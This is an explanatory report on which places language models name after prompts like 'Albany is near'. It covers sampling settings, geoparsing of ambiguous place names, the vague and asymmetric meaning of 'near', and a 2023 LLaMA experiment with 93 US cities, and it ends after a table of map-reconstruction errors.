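# Geographic bias in language model completions about nearness: which places models name as reference points and which they leave out

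## How a language model completes a sentence about a place

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "Albany is near", it might add "Troy, New York". The added text is called the completion, Albany is the prompt city, and Troy is the named city. The model usually supplies a place name because the prompt stops where one belongs. Over many completions, it names some places far more often than others. Geographic bias here means naming certain places more often than distance and population explain.

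The example comes from *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser, 2023), which collected completions for 93 US cities to test whether a model's output reflects the meaning of "near". The study was not about bias, but the same kind of completion raises the question of which cities models name as reference points for other cities and which they leave out. When a model leaves a city out, that may be a fault, or it may be only what anyone would expect for a small town beside a large one.

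### From the prompt to a name

A model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems give different answers to the same request, describes how a model generates text. Given "Albany is near", the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Separate software called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. A name like "Schenectady" probably takes several rounds.

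Under greedy decoding, the decoder always takes the most probable token, so "Albany is near" yields the same city every time if the set-up stays the same. Under sampling, the decoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a random number in that range and takes the token whose segment contains it, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten.

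To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each city is a single token and only four cities can follow the prompt. The third row of the table gives an invented distribution over them, and the other rows show how two common settings change it.

| Setting | Troy | Schenectady | Saratoga Springs | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 52% | 30% | 14% | 4% |
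| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 2 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

Temperature, written T, divides every score before the softmax. If z is a city's score, its probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates. This is equivalent to raising each probability in the third row to the power 1/T and rescaling so they sum to one. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring city and a high one makes the probabilities more even, but the order of the cities never changes. According to the textbook chapter *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026), temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, only how the decoder explores it. Even so, Boston's share rises from 1% in the first row to 12% in the fourth, so two maps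 of the same model could look quite different if their makers chose different temperatures.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. With k = 2, Boston drops out and cannot appear, however often the sampling is repeated. Bhandari and colleagues used mild settings, with a temperature of 0.9 and a k of 100. That temperature barely changes the invented figures, and a hundred candidates at each step allow many different places. A small town still cannot appear if its first token ranks below the hundredth.

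### One answer and five hundred

A single completion is weak evidence of how often a model names each place. A model that completes the sentence as "Albany is near Troy" may name Troy half the time or almost always. At temperature 1 in the table, a single completion also has a 95% chance of not naming Boston.

In 500 draws, Boston would come up about 25 times, and chance alone would seldom push the count below 15 or above 35. Troy's share would usually fall within five percentage points of its true 50%. A city with a probability of 1 in 500 would still have a better than one-in-three chance of never appearing. Bhandari and colleagues drew 500 completions per prompt city, fifty from each of ten different prompts, so the counts combine ten slightly different distributions. Pooling these counts over all the prompt cities also gives a city's naming share, the fraction of all completions that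 name it.

Researchers can also compute the probability of each completion directly, without sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number and did this for every possible answer. A number's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens and the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, "1" and "17" would overlap, just as "Kansas" and "Kansas City" would on a list of places. The results matched sampling well in the one case that Ansari checked. The calculation gave the most likely number a probability of 57.9%, and that number made up 58.7% of the valid answers among 5,000 samples.

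The method separates the model's own distribution from the decoder's effect on it, which sampling answers cannot do. It also works for rare answers. However, it needs a list of candidates in advance. That list is trivial for the numbers from 1 to 100, but for places someone would have to choose the cities first. The calculation would then miss any town not on the list, which is a drawback when the question is which towns a model leaves out.

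### Base models, chat models and prompts

The model described so far is a base model, trained only to continue text. LLaMA, which Bhandari and colleagues used for their nearness completions, is a base model. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer users. Alpaca, which they tried on a different task, is LLaMA with this kind of further training.

A base model treats "Albany is near" as the beginning of a document. People usually give a chat model a request instead, such as "Name a city near Albany", and the software wraps it in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. So comparisons between the two kinds of model often change the prompt's wording as well as the model.

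The further training also tends to narrow the distribution, sometimes drastically. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-trained versions, and in every pair the trained version spread its probability less evenly over the numbers it could choose. Ansari measured the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread perfectly even. For one small Google model choosing a number from 1 to 30, that share rose from 0.135 to 0.966 after training, with nearly all of the probability on 17.

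*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the same tendency in models asked to draw from a stated distribution. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the gap between the requested distribution and the model's answers grew at each stage after the base model, from 0.236 to 0.442 on a similar scale.

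Raising the temperature does not necessarily make a model's answers more varied. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the top answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o scored more than 14 points higher than the runner-up, which makes it over a million times as probable at temperature 1. They estimate that a 70/30 split between the two would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

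The format of the request may also affect completions, separately from training. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared story writing by base and instruction-trained models, using both plain text to continue and the chat format. Instruction training made the stories less varied, and the chat format typically reduced variety further.

None of these tests involved place names. If the pattern also holds for place names, 500 completions from a chat model might nearly all name the same city, and a map made with a base model would be a poor guide to what users of a chat model see.

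Prompts also differ in whether they include worked examples. "Albany is near" is a zero-shot prompt because it has none. A few-shot prompt puts examples first, as in "Dallas is near Fort Worth. Oakland is near San Francisco. Albany is near". The examples make the next words more likely to be a city rather than, for instance, "the Hudson River" or "the end of its budget year", but they don't change the model itself.

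Examples in the prompt made a large difference in a separate test, in which Bhandari and colleagues had models complete sentences giving a city's latitude and longitude. OPT, another base model, produced usable coordinates for 18% of cities with no examples and for 98% with three. In a typical failure, a zero-shot prompt about Lobito produced the correct statement that Lobito is in Angola, but no coordinates. OPT's average error also rose with the examples, from 2,452 km to 6,830 km. The researchers think that examples lead a model to produce coordinates even for cities whose coordinates were not in its training text, when it would otherwise have written something else. Similarly, few-shot prompts with "near" could produce more names per city, including names with little basis in the training text.

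The examples may also influence the answer. A prompt that mentions San Francisco might make San Francisco slightly more probable as the next city. To limit the equivalent problem with numbers, Ansari used example answers that were not already the base models' most likely answers. Another way to limit the effect is to vary the examples between prompts, so that no single pair of cities affects all the answers.

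### From a name to a point on the map

Suppose the model draws "Troy" and completes the sentence as "Albany is near Troy, on the east bank of the Hudson". To put Troy on a map, software has to do what geographers call geoparsing. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Geoparsing*, split this into recognition, which picks out "Troy" as a place name, and resolution, which identifies which Troy is meant and attaches coordinates. For resolution, the software typically consults a gazetteer, a list of places with their locations. One of the largest, GeoNames, holds over 25 million names and 4.8 million populated places, each with a latitude and a longitude. A heatmap then colours each area by how many of these points fall there.

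Finding a place name is easier, at least in a short sentence, than deciding which of the places that share it is meant. The second task is especially hard in North America. In *Bootstrapping toponym classifiers* (2003), Smith and Mann examined a worldwide thesaurus of over a million place names and found that 57.1% of the names in North and Central America belonged to more than one place, compared with 16.6% in Europe. They counted 73 Springfields and 91 Washingtons. They attributed the repetition partly to colonists who reused the names of places they had left and to the habit of naming towns after people.

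The prompt city can also be ambiguous. When Bhandari and colleagues wrote just "Albany", the named places clustered around both Albany, New York and Albany, California. When they wrote "Albany, New York", the places were almost always near the Albany in New York. A study that leaves out the state may therefore record an answer as distant when it is sensible for a different Albany.

The software can also misplace the location the model names, because of the rule it uses to choose among places with the same name. Liu and colleagues point out that many tools prefer the most populous one, and Karimzadeh warns in *The Geography of Place Names in the United States* that systems built around prominent places have difficulty finding text about Paris, Texas. In the Albany example, this rule would select Troy, Michigan, because it has more people than Troy, New York. The model's correct answer would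 then appear on the map as an error, almost 800 km to the west in the suburbs of Detroit.

Such rules are still used because they do well on average. In the news text that Smith and Mann studied, always guessing the state or country that most often went with a name was correct about 86% of the time. But the mistakes fall on the less prominent places. These mistakes are especially harmful for a map of which towns a model names, because they move points from small places to large ones and can create a regional skew that wasn't in the completions.

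Choosing the Troy closest to Albany would fix this case but is a bad rule for a study of nearness. The rule assumes that the named city is close by, which is what the study is meant to test, and it would make the measured distances too short whatever the model had written. Using the state name is safer when the completion includes one. News writers often add the state when they first mention a smaller place, so a model trained on such text may well do the same.

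Language models can now do part of this work. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2026) had one model pick out the place names in aid reports and another search GeoNames, using the surrounding text to choose between candidates. Of the locations this system returned, 91% were within 161 km (100 miles) of the right spot, compared with 83% for an older rule-based tool. This is a clear improvement, but 161 km is a wide margin for judging nearness. Troy is about 10 km from Albany, yet a point 100 km from Troy would still count as correct. The system also has the same gaps as GeoNames.

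Results from Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, suggest that a model can't simply replace the gazetteer either. They tested how well five text encoders, relatively small models that turn text into numbers for comparison, matched place names to places. One of their best set-ups used a gazetteer's hierarchy of countries and regions, yet it found the right country less than half the time for names in parts of the United States. They suspect that repeated European names are one cause.

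Bhandari and colleagues processed the completions with Stanza, a language-processing toolkit, and drew their maps with Folium. They do not say which gazetteer they used to locate the named cities or how they chose between places with the same name, so readers cannot tell how many points on the heatmaps mark the wrong town.

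## What "near", "close to" and "far from" mean

Knowing where a named city is doesn't settle whether it was a good answer. Troy is clearly near Albany and Los Angeles clearly isn't, but people could reasonably disagree about Boston, which is about 220 km away. Hund and Plumert (2007), who studied how young children understand the word "by", start from a definition in a 1986 book by Herskovits, in which one object is near another if the distance between them is no greater than some threshold. The threshold depends on the context, so the difficulty in applying the definition is deciding what the threshold should be.

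### A threshold with no exact value

If a town 10 km from Albany is near it, then so is a town one metre further out, because nobody would notice the difference. The same reasoning applies to every further metre, so eventually Los Angeles is near Albany too. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which the Greek philosopher Eubulides posed in the fourth century BC by asking how many stones make a heap. The conclusion is absurd, so the reasoning must fail somewhere, but it doesn't seem to fail at any particular metre.

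Minock and Mollevik (2013), in *Context-dependent ‘near’ and ‘far’ in spatial databases via supervaluation*, wanted databases to answer questions such as which restaurants are near a university. They point out that vagueness differs from a lack of information. If a restaurant is neither near nor far, measuring the distance more accurately doesn't usually settle whether it is near.

They solve this by considering every threshold that fits what people have already said. Suppose distances are whole kilometres, and someone has said that a place 2 km away is near and a place 10 km away is not. If "near" means closer than some whole number of kilometres, that number could be anything from 3 to 10. A place 1 km away is near on all eight thresholds, and a place 11 km away is near on none. A place 5 km away is near on five of the eight, so the system leaves it undecided.

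Nearness is also not transitive. Albany may be near Springfield, Massachusetts, and Springfield near Boston, without Albany being near Boston.

Studies that asked people about real places found the same vagueness. Fisher and Orf (1991) had people judge what was near or close on a university campus, and Worboys (2001), in *Nearness relations in environmental space*, also tested "near" on a campus. A plain yes or no was too coarse for analysing the answers, so Worboys tried degrees of nearness, regions with broad boundaries, and a logic with four truth values. Duckham and Worboys used three truth values in a further analysis of experimental data. Campus distances are far too short to show how far apart "near" cities can be, but there is no reason to expect a sharper boundary between near and not near for cities.

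"Near" has no exact boundary, so a study that marks completions right or wrong has to choose one. With a limit of 100 km, a city 99 km away counts as correct and one 101 km away counts as an error. Reporting the distances themselves, or results for several limits, makes the findings depend less on one arbitrary number.

### "Close to" and "far from"

For towns, "close to" means much the same as "near". Aflaki, Stock and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Semantic Similarity of Geospatial Prepositions*, compared 24 prepositions by asking people to match 720 expressions to whichever of 55 diagrams best showed their meaning. One difference was that people used "close to" rather than "near" for pairs of lines, such as a road and a river. Towns on a national map are more like points, so this difference should hardly matter for completions about them.

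A place can be neither "near" nor "far from" another. Minock and Mollevik give each context two distance thresholds. A place is near if its distance is below the lower threshold and far if its distance is above the higher one. For a ten-minute stroll, their example sets the thresholds at 240 and 600, presumably in metres, so a café 400 metres away would be neither near nor far.

"Near" also narrows down the answer more than "far from" does. *Geo-referencing Place from Everyday Natural Language Descriptions* (2017) describes a system that locates places from what people write about them. The system uses "near" but ignores "far", because "far" would leave an unlimited area to search.

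Many more places are far from Albany than near it. If "near" means within 100 km, the circle around Albany covers about 31,000 square km, equivalent to 0.4% of the area of the contiguous United States. If "far" means more than 500 km away, at least nine-tenths of the country qualifies. Miami, Fresno and thousands of other places are all correct completions of "Albany is far from", so a model's choice among them must depend more on influences other than distance, such as how often each place occurs in its training text. A map of "far from" completions may therefore reveal a model's bias towards certain places, but it is a weak test of the model's geographic knowledge.

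"Close to" and "far from" also have common uses unrelated to place, as in "the city is close to bankruptcy" or "the city is far from perfect". A base model may complete prompts this way, so researchers could get fewer place names from these phrases than from the same number of completions with "near".

### Scale, travel and size

How far away something can be and still count as "near" depends heavily on what kind of thing it is. *Towards Geocoding Spatial Expressions* (2019) contrasts living in a country near Mexico with living in a city near Columbus, Ohio. The country can be many hundreds of kilometres from Mexico, but a city that far from Columbus would not count as near it.

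The purpose and means of travel matter too. Minock and Mollevik ask whether a person looking for somewhere near is walking or driving, whether it is raining, and whether they want a restaurant or a hospital. *Exploring Spatial Representations in the Historical Lake District Texts* (2024) reports that "near" usually implied real proximity in older writing about the English Lake District, but that some of the places it linked were more than two or three hours' walk apart. That is at least 10 to 15 km, about the distance from Albany to Troy or a little more. Haris, Cohn and Stell (2025), in *A semantic and context-dependent approach to the interpretation of ‘near’*, studied the same region's travel narratives, which go back to the 16th century, and also treat nearness as dependent on the type and size of the objects. A language model learns from both old travel writing and modern property listings,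 and the prompt "Albany is near" doesn't indicate which kind of distance is appropriate.

The size of the objects also affects how people interpret "near". Carlson and Covey (2005) gave people descriptions of where one object was in relation to another and asked them to estimate the distance. People accepted a greater distance as near when the objects were large. Size affected the estimates even when the descriptions used words such as "left", which don't specify a distance.

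The centre of a large object is further from its surroundings than the centre of a small one, but this can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared when people estimated the distance from edge to edge.

If the same holds for cities, a large city is a correct answer for more prompt cities than a small one is. Suppose a town counts as near a large city within 80 km and near a small one within 30 km. The larger circle has about seven times the area, so it would contain about seven times as many towns if they were spread evenly. The system that ignores "far" uses a similar assumption, since its search area for "near" expands with the area of the reference place and the area of the wider setting.

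Whether a place counts as near can also depend on what else is around. Hund and Plumert suggest that children may judge whether an object is near by both its distance and how that compares with the distances of other objects. If the same is true of cities, the threshold for "near" would be longer in thinly populated areas. A city 150 km away might be near where nothing else is closer, but not in New Jersey, where dozens of places are. A single national limit would then count sensible answers about isolated western cities as errors. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), language models' own boundary between close and far also changed with the format of the question.

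### Why the suburb is near the city

People say that Yonkers is near New York much more readily than they say that New York is near Yonkers, although the distance is the same both ways.

Talmy (2000), in *Figure and Ground in Language*, observes that "The bike is near the house" is an ordinary sentence and "The house is near the bike" is a peculiar one, although the distance is the same in both. He explains that such a sentence states a distance but also uses the position of one object, the Ground, to locate another, the Figure. The listener must be able to rely on the Ground's position, and Grounds tend to be larger, more permanent and more familiar than Figures.

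A sentence with "near" always uses one object to locate another. The reference object tends to be larger and more permanent, but the situation can override this. Talmy imagines a small town where everyone knows that a famous resident always parks a bicycle in the same spot. A person giving directions there could sensibly say that a house is near the bike. The roles remain distinct even when both orders sound equally natural. "John is near Harry" uses Harry to locate John, and "Harry is near John" does the opposite.

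"Albany is near" makes Albany the Figure and leaves the Ground blank. Completing it therefore means naming a place that would help someone find Albany, which is not necessarily the closest place. For a suburb, one place often meets both criteria, because the big city is close and well known. But Albany's close neighbours, Troy and Schenectady, are smaller than Albany, and a reader who doesn't know where Albany is probably doesn't know where they are either. New York City would be more useful to that reader, but it is over 200 km away. A model could reasonably name either kind of place, so scoring completions by distance alone would penalise a reasonable answer.

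Well-known places also distort people's estimates of distance. Tversky (1992), in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, describes a 1980 experiment by Sadalla and colleagues at Arizona State University. They identified campus landmarks by asking students how familiar each place was and whether they knew its location. Students then estimated distances with either a landmark or a lesser-known place as the reference point. They judged an ordinary building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building.

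In six later experiments, reported in *Symmetry and Asymmetry of Human Spatial Memory*, McNamara and Diwadkar (1997) asked people to estimate distances between campus buildings and between locations on maps they had just learned. Estimates often differed by direction when one place was a landmark and the other was an ordinary neighbour, but were typically the same both ways for other pairs. The asymmetry therefore depends on a difference in prominence between the two places, and one would expect more of it between New York and Yonkers than between two similar towns.

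It is less clear whether the asymmetry affects what is true or only what people would normally say. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) takes the second view, at least for practical purposes. Its method locates places missing from gazetteers by using the labels on biological specimens, where "near" is by far the most common spatial term. If a label puts a specimen near Ashburton, the method reverses the relation and uses the specimen's known position to locate Ashburton. The paper acknowledges Talmy's point about reference objects but treats "near" as effectively symmetric.

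Worboys thinks that nearness itself can be asymmetric, for instance where population is unevenly distributed. The size effect gives some support to this. With the invented limits of 80 km for a large city and 30 km for a town, a town 60 km from a large city is near the city, but the city is not near the town.

The symmetric view is easy to apply to completions. Under it, "New York is near Yonkers" is correct, as it should be in a test of geographical knowledge. But a count of which cities a model names must distinguish that sentence from "Yonkers is near New York", because people don't use the two orders equally often. Duckham and Worboys also looked for small sets of landmarks from which one can partly infer which other places are near each other. If people organise their surroundings in this way, a few prominent places will serve as reference points for many others, and some concentration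 of names is normal.

### Borders and viewpoints in memory

The people who wrote a model's training text had mental maps with systematic errors. *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (1978), by Stevens and Coupe, reports three experiments on one kind of error. In one task, people drew a line on a circle, with north at the top, to show the direction from one American city to another. Most thought Reno, Nevada, was east of San Diego, California, when it is northwest. Most also put Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, when it is further south.

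Stevens and Coupe suggest that people make these errors because they remember which state each city is in and where the states are, then infer the cities' relative positions from that. For example, people infer that Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is mostly east of California. People who learned artificial maps with the same structure made the same kind of error, which makes it less likely that the errors come from something peculiar to the western states.

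Grouping also affects how people estimate distance. Tversky reports that Hirtle and Jonides (1985) identified how individual residents of Ann Arbor, Michigan, grouped the city's landmarks, then asked them to estimate the distances between landmarks. The residents underestimated distances within a group relative to distances between groups. If states act as groups in the same way, writers may be more likely to call two cities near each other when both are in the same state, and a model could learn that habit from their writing.

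Judgments of distance also depend on viewpoint. Holyoak and Mah (1982), whose study Tversky also describes, asked people in Ann Arbor to judge the distances between seven cities from San Francisco to New York. Some imagined themselves on the east coast and others on the west coast. They exaggerated the distances between cities close to their imagined position, relative to those further away. Imagining a position was enough to change their viewpoint, since none of them was on either coast. A writer on one side of the country might therefore treat cities on the other side as closer together than they are.

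These experiments measured remembered directions and distances rather than the use of "near", so applying them to written text is a guess. They still give a reason not to assume that human usage is geographically accurate and that a model's errors come from failing to copy it.

### Two hundred thousand uses of "near"

The closest human counterpart to a model's completions comes from Derungs and Purves (2016), who studied how "near" links place names on the web. They used an n-gram model, essentially a table of how often short sequences of words occur. Microsoft had compiled the model from more than 100 billion web pages, and the researchers used the text of pages its search engine had indexed for the US market in 2013.

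They had first checked how people use "near" in smaller collections. An ordinary noun most often comes before it, as in "mountains near Glasgow". In the yearbooks of the Alpine Club, about 160 of some 1,700 uses had a name on both sides. Even at that share, about a tenth, there would be a great many such uses on the web.

For each place A on a list, the researchers submitted the phrase "A near" and retrieved up to 100 of the most likely next words. If a word was a place name, they recorded the pair. If it was only the beginning of one, like "New", they added it to the phrase and queried again. This is much like collecting completions from a base model, with A as the prompt city. The main difference is that the table they queried covers sequences of only a few words, so anything earlier in the sentence has no effect.

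Derungs and Purves discarded about 90% of the more than 200,000 expressions the method produced because they were too ambiguous. There are American towns called Home, Dennis and Kathleen, and the most frequent "place names" in the raw data included "time", "may" and "good". When several places shared a name, the researchers kept the most populous. They gave less weight to names that appeared in the text much more often than the place's population would suggest, reasoning that such names probably had another meaning.

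This cleaning was essential because, before it, the distances between paired US towns looked much like those between towns chosen at random. Afterwards, about 14,000 pairs remained, with a median distance of about 250 km. A stricter filter, limited to places with more than 10,000 inhabitants, left about 3,000 pairs and gave almost the same median. The distances were smaller than those between random pairs but greater than those between nearest neighbours, so "near" on the web does not mean "nearest".

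Within cities, the researchers used points of interest such as parks and squares. The median distance between "near" pairs was 4 km in New York, 19 km in Los Angeles and 25 km in San Francisco. Some of this difference arises because the points in New York lay within a smaller area. But New York still stood out when the researchers divided the distances by the average distance between random points in each city. Its "near" pairs were concentrated in Manhattan, while those in Los Angeles tended to follow the main highways. Derungs and Purves suggest that "near" means walking distance in New York and driving distance in Los Angeles.

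The national figure of 250 km needs more caution, because it would count both Boston and New York City as near Albany. One likely cause is the rule about the most populous place, which would move the Troy in "Troy near Albany" to Michigan. The method could also cut names short, because it recorded a pair whenever the next word was itself a place name. For example, "an apartment in Albany near Washington Park" could count as a link between Albany and Washington. Both errors can turn a short distance into a long one, so the typical distance writers had in mind was probably well below 250 km.

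The most important result for geographic bias is that pairs in which the second place was more populous were nearly twice as common as pairs in which it was less populous. For single-word names, the researchers could also compare probabilities, and these too were higher when the second place was larger. Talmy's account predicts this, because the second place is the Ground.

Another possible explanation is that large cities occur more often in text of every kind, so their names would be likely to follow "near" even if writers using the word had no preference for large reference points. The researchers found a correlation of 0.58 between the population and frequency rankings of the 100 places with more than 200,000 inhabitants. A comparison with a neutral phrase such as "Albany and" would help separate the two explanations, since "and" doesn't use one place to locate the other.

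### What a copy of ordinary usage would look like

Whichever explanation is right, a model that learns from such text will tend to name large cities after "near", even if it reproduces human usage perfectly. A skew toward large cities is therefore not by itself an error, so this report defines geographic bias as only the part of the skew that distance and population don't explain.

The web pairs also give a rough idea of how strong the skew should be. The second place was larger in just under two-thirds of them, a ratio of nearly two to one. Those pairs also tended to be more probable, so the share among sampled completions should be somewhat higher, though still well short of 100%. A model that almost never named a place smaller than the prompt city would be exaggerating the habit.

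However, the expected share of completions that name a larger place depends on the prompt cities. No US city is larger than New York, so every correct completion of "New York is near" that names a US place names a smaller one. Small towns almost always have a larger place nearby. A study that uses mostly large prompt cities should therefore find fewer completions that name a larger place than the web pairs suggest, even if the model follows ordinary usage exactly. Any comparison needs a baseline that accounts for the size of the prompt cities.

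A model that follows ordinary usage will seldom name a small town that people seldom use as a reference point, even when it is the closest place to the prompt city. The model has used "near" correctly, but its completions still leave out the town.

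## The experiment with 93 US cities and its heatmaps

Derungs and Purves drew their pairs of places from a table of word sequences. In 2023, Bhandari and colleagues at George Mason University tried something similar with a neural language model. They tested whether the word "near" makes a model name closer cities than it otherwise would, which they took as a sign of "geospatial awareness". They chose their cities, prompts and statistics for that purpose, which limits what the results can show about regional bias.

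The full results are in a preprint. The four-page version that Bhandari and colleagues presented at a conference in Hamburg that November keeps the conclusion and the two maps comparing "Albany" with "Albany, New York". It leaves out the other sixteen maps and the comparison with training text, which checked whether that text could explain the results.

### The model and the cities

The test of "near" was the second of three experiments. The first, the coordinate test already described, covered 3,527 cities around the world. Based on its results, the researchers chose the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA for the other two. That model's lowest average error was 386 km, compared with 2,612 km for the best earlier method, which used much simpler numerical representations of words.

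That comparison favors LLaMA, because it gave coordinates for only 31% of the cities with the wording that resulted in 386 km. With another wording, it gave coordinates for 89% of them with an average error of 864 km, still only a third of the earlier figure.

For the second experiment, the researchers chose 93 cities in the contiguous United States, balancing city size against coverage of most states. The list averages about two cities per state, so thinly populated states have far more weight on it than in the population. It includes Havre, Montana, which has fewer than 10,000 people, as well as Dallas and Indianapolis.

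### Four phrases and ten prompts

The researchers tested each prompt city with "is near", "is close to", "is far from" and, as a neutral control, "and". The control is needed because writers often mention neighbouring cities together, so a model might name a close city after any word. The researchers also ran each prompt both with the state name, as in "Albany, New York is near", and without it.

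If every phrase was treated the same way, the ten prompts and 500 completions for each of the 93 cities make 46,500 completions per phrase. Four phrases, each run with and without the state, bring the total to 372,000.

Each example in a prompt paired a random city from the list with the closest other city on the list. A prompt might begin with "Dallas is near Fort Worth" and end with "Albany is near". The researchers used prompts with three examples and prompts with none, but they don't say which kind produced the maps and statistics. It was probably the kind with examples, because without examples there is only one possible prompt for each city and phrase.

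"Closest" here means closest among the 93. If 93 cities were scattered at random across the contiguous states, the average distance between each city and its closest neighbor would be about 145 km. Real cities are more clustered, but some of the examples probably still described cities more than 100 km apart as near each other.

### What the maps show

The cities that LLaMA named after "near" and "close to" were closer to the prompt city, and those named after "far from" tended to be further away. Bhandari and colleagues chart the distances but don't give the averages. They also map the places named for Albany, Fort Worth, Havre, and Fresno, with one heatmap for each of the four phrases.

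On almost all the maps for "near" and "close to", the hotspot, the patch where most of the points fall, is centred on the prompt city. On the maps for "far from", the hotspots are further away. On the maps for "and", the points are spread across the country with no clear hotspot.

The maps for Fort Worth and Havre are similar, which suggests that the effect of "near" doesn't depend on a well-known neighbour. Fort Worth is about 50 km from Dallas, so a model could do well there by repeating a famous pair of names. Havre is a small town with no large city nearby.

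National heatmaps are too coarse to show which places LLaMA used as reference points. The map would look much the same whether a hotspot over Albany consisted mostly of Troy, 10 km away, or mostly of Springfield, Massachusetts, more than 100 km away. The maps for "and" may be more useful for studying bias, because those prompts don't call for a nearby place and the model's general preferences can affect the completions more. But the researchers needed these maps only to show the absence of a hotspot, and they don't list the places that the points represent.

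### The second Albany

When the prompt gave only "Albany", a second hotspot appeared, which Bhandari and colleagues treat as a limitation of the model. They attribute it to Albany, California, an odd location because there are larger Albanys elsewhere.

Albany, New York, had 99,224 people in the 2020 census, according to the US Census Bureau's QuickFacts page *Albany city, New York*. In the same census, Albany in Georgia had 69,647, Albany in Oregon had 56,472 and Albany in California had 20,271. If population had determined LLaMA's second hotspot, it would have been in Georgia, whose Albany has more than three times as many people as California's. A misreading of the map is unlikely, even between the Albanys in California and Oregon, because they are about 750 km apart.

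One possible reason is that Albany, California, borders Berkeley and lies across the bay from San Francisco. Writers have good reason to describe a small suburb as "near" its famous neighbours. Albany, Georgia, is larger but has no neighbour as well known. If so, the word "near" in the prompt favours the Californian Albany, and a prompt such as "Albany and" might not.

The examples in the prompts could also be the cause. Each of the ten prompts produced a tenth of the completions for Albany, so one or two prompts with Californian pairs among their examples could have produced a visible hotspot.

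A third possibility is that some place names were mapped to the wrong locations. Columbus, Georgia, is a plausible answer for Albany, Georgia, but software that picks the most populous place with a given name would put the point in Ohio. Completions about Albany, Georgia, might then be scattered over the map without forming a hotspot. This explanation works less well for Albany, Oregon, because the obvious answer there is Salem, and Oregon's Salem is the most populous one.

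The comparison suggests that population alone doesn't determine which place a model associates with a shared name, and that a small place in a much-discussed region may be favored over larger ones elsewhere. But this is a single example, and the researchers didn't investigate it further.

### What the counts correlate with

Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the training text could explain the completions. They counted how often LLaMA named each city on the list after each prompt city, then compared these counts with distance and with two measures from CC100, a large collection of web text. Text frequency is how often a city's name occurs, and co-occurrence is how often two cities' names occur in the same sentence.

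The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the city pairs on two measures. A value of 1 means the order is the same, −1 means it is reversed, and 0 means there is no consistent relation.

| Correlation of completion counts with | "near" | "close to" | "far from" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two cities | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Co-occurrence of the two cities | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
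| Text frequency of the prompt city | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Text frequency of the named city | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The negative values for distance mean that LLaMA named closer cities more often. This tendency appeared even after "and", but it was much stronger after "near".

Even a model that used "near" perfectly could have a correlation about as weak as −0.33. Suppose that, for each prompt city, it named only the three closest of the other 92 cities, all equally often. The remaining 89 would tie at zero, and the ties would limit the correlation to about −0.31 if one ranked the cities separately for each prompt city. The difference between the correlations for "near" and "and" is therefore more informative than the size of either one.

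The last row of the table is the most relevant to geographic bias. After "and", LLaMA tended to name cities that occur often in web text. After "near", this tendency remained but was less than half as strong, presumably because most of the famous cities were too far away.

The correlations for "far from" are harder to explain. The correlation with text frequency was only 0.13, even though so many cities are far from any given prompt city that one would expect frequently mentioned ones to dominate. The other three correlations were even closer to zero. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the lack of a relation with distance to the vagueness of the phrase. Another possibility is that many completions didn't name a place, which would leave few names to count.

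All these correlations cover only the 93 cities. Answers that name an unlisted town aren't counted, so "Albany is near Troy" counts only if Troy is on the list. The correlations may show a preference among the listed cities, but they can't show whether LLaMA neglects small towns.

### Rebuilding the map from the counts

The third experiment tested whether the counts are enough to work out where the cities are. It used multidimensional scaling, which takes the distance between every pair of points and arranges the points on a flat surface so that the distances between them match the original ones as closely as possible.

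The researchers converted completion counts to distances by taking their reciprocals. If one city appeared 50 times in LLaMA's completions and another appeared twice, they used distances of 1/50 and 1/2, aiming to place the first city much closer to the prompt city. For "far from," they used the counts directly, since a higher count should mean a greater distance.

An arrangement produced this way can come out at the wrong angle or scale. The researchers therefore used 92 of the cities to calculate the rotation, shift and change of scale that best matched the arrangement to the cities' true coordinates. They applied the same adjustment to the remaining city, measured how far it landed from its true position, and repeated the process for every city. They also did this separately within each of the Census Bureau's nine divisions of states. The table gives the average errors in kilometres.

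| Source of the distances | Whole country | Within a division |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 | 57 |
| Distances in LLaMA's completions | 347 | 177 |
| "near" counts | 751 | 329 |
| "close to" counts | 782 | 324 |
| Co-occurrence in CC100 | 1,237 | 426 |
| "and" counts | 1,360 | 454 |
| "far from" counts | 1,383 | 456 |
| Random | 1,440 | 483 |

Even the true distances give an error of 190 km, probably because the method flattens a curved surface and treats degrees of longitude and latitude as equal in length.

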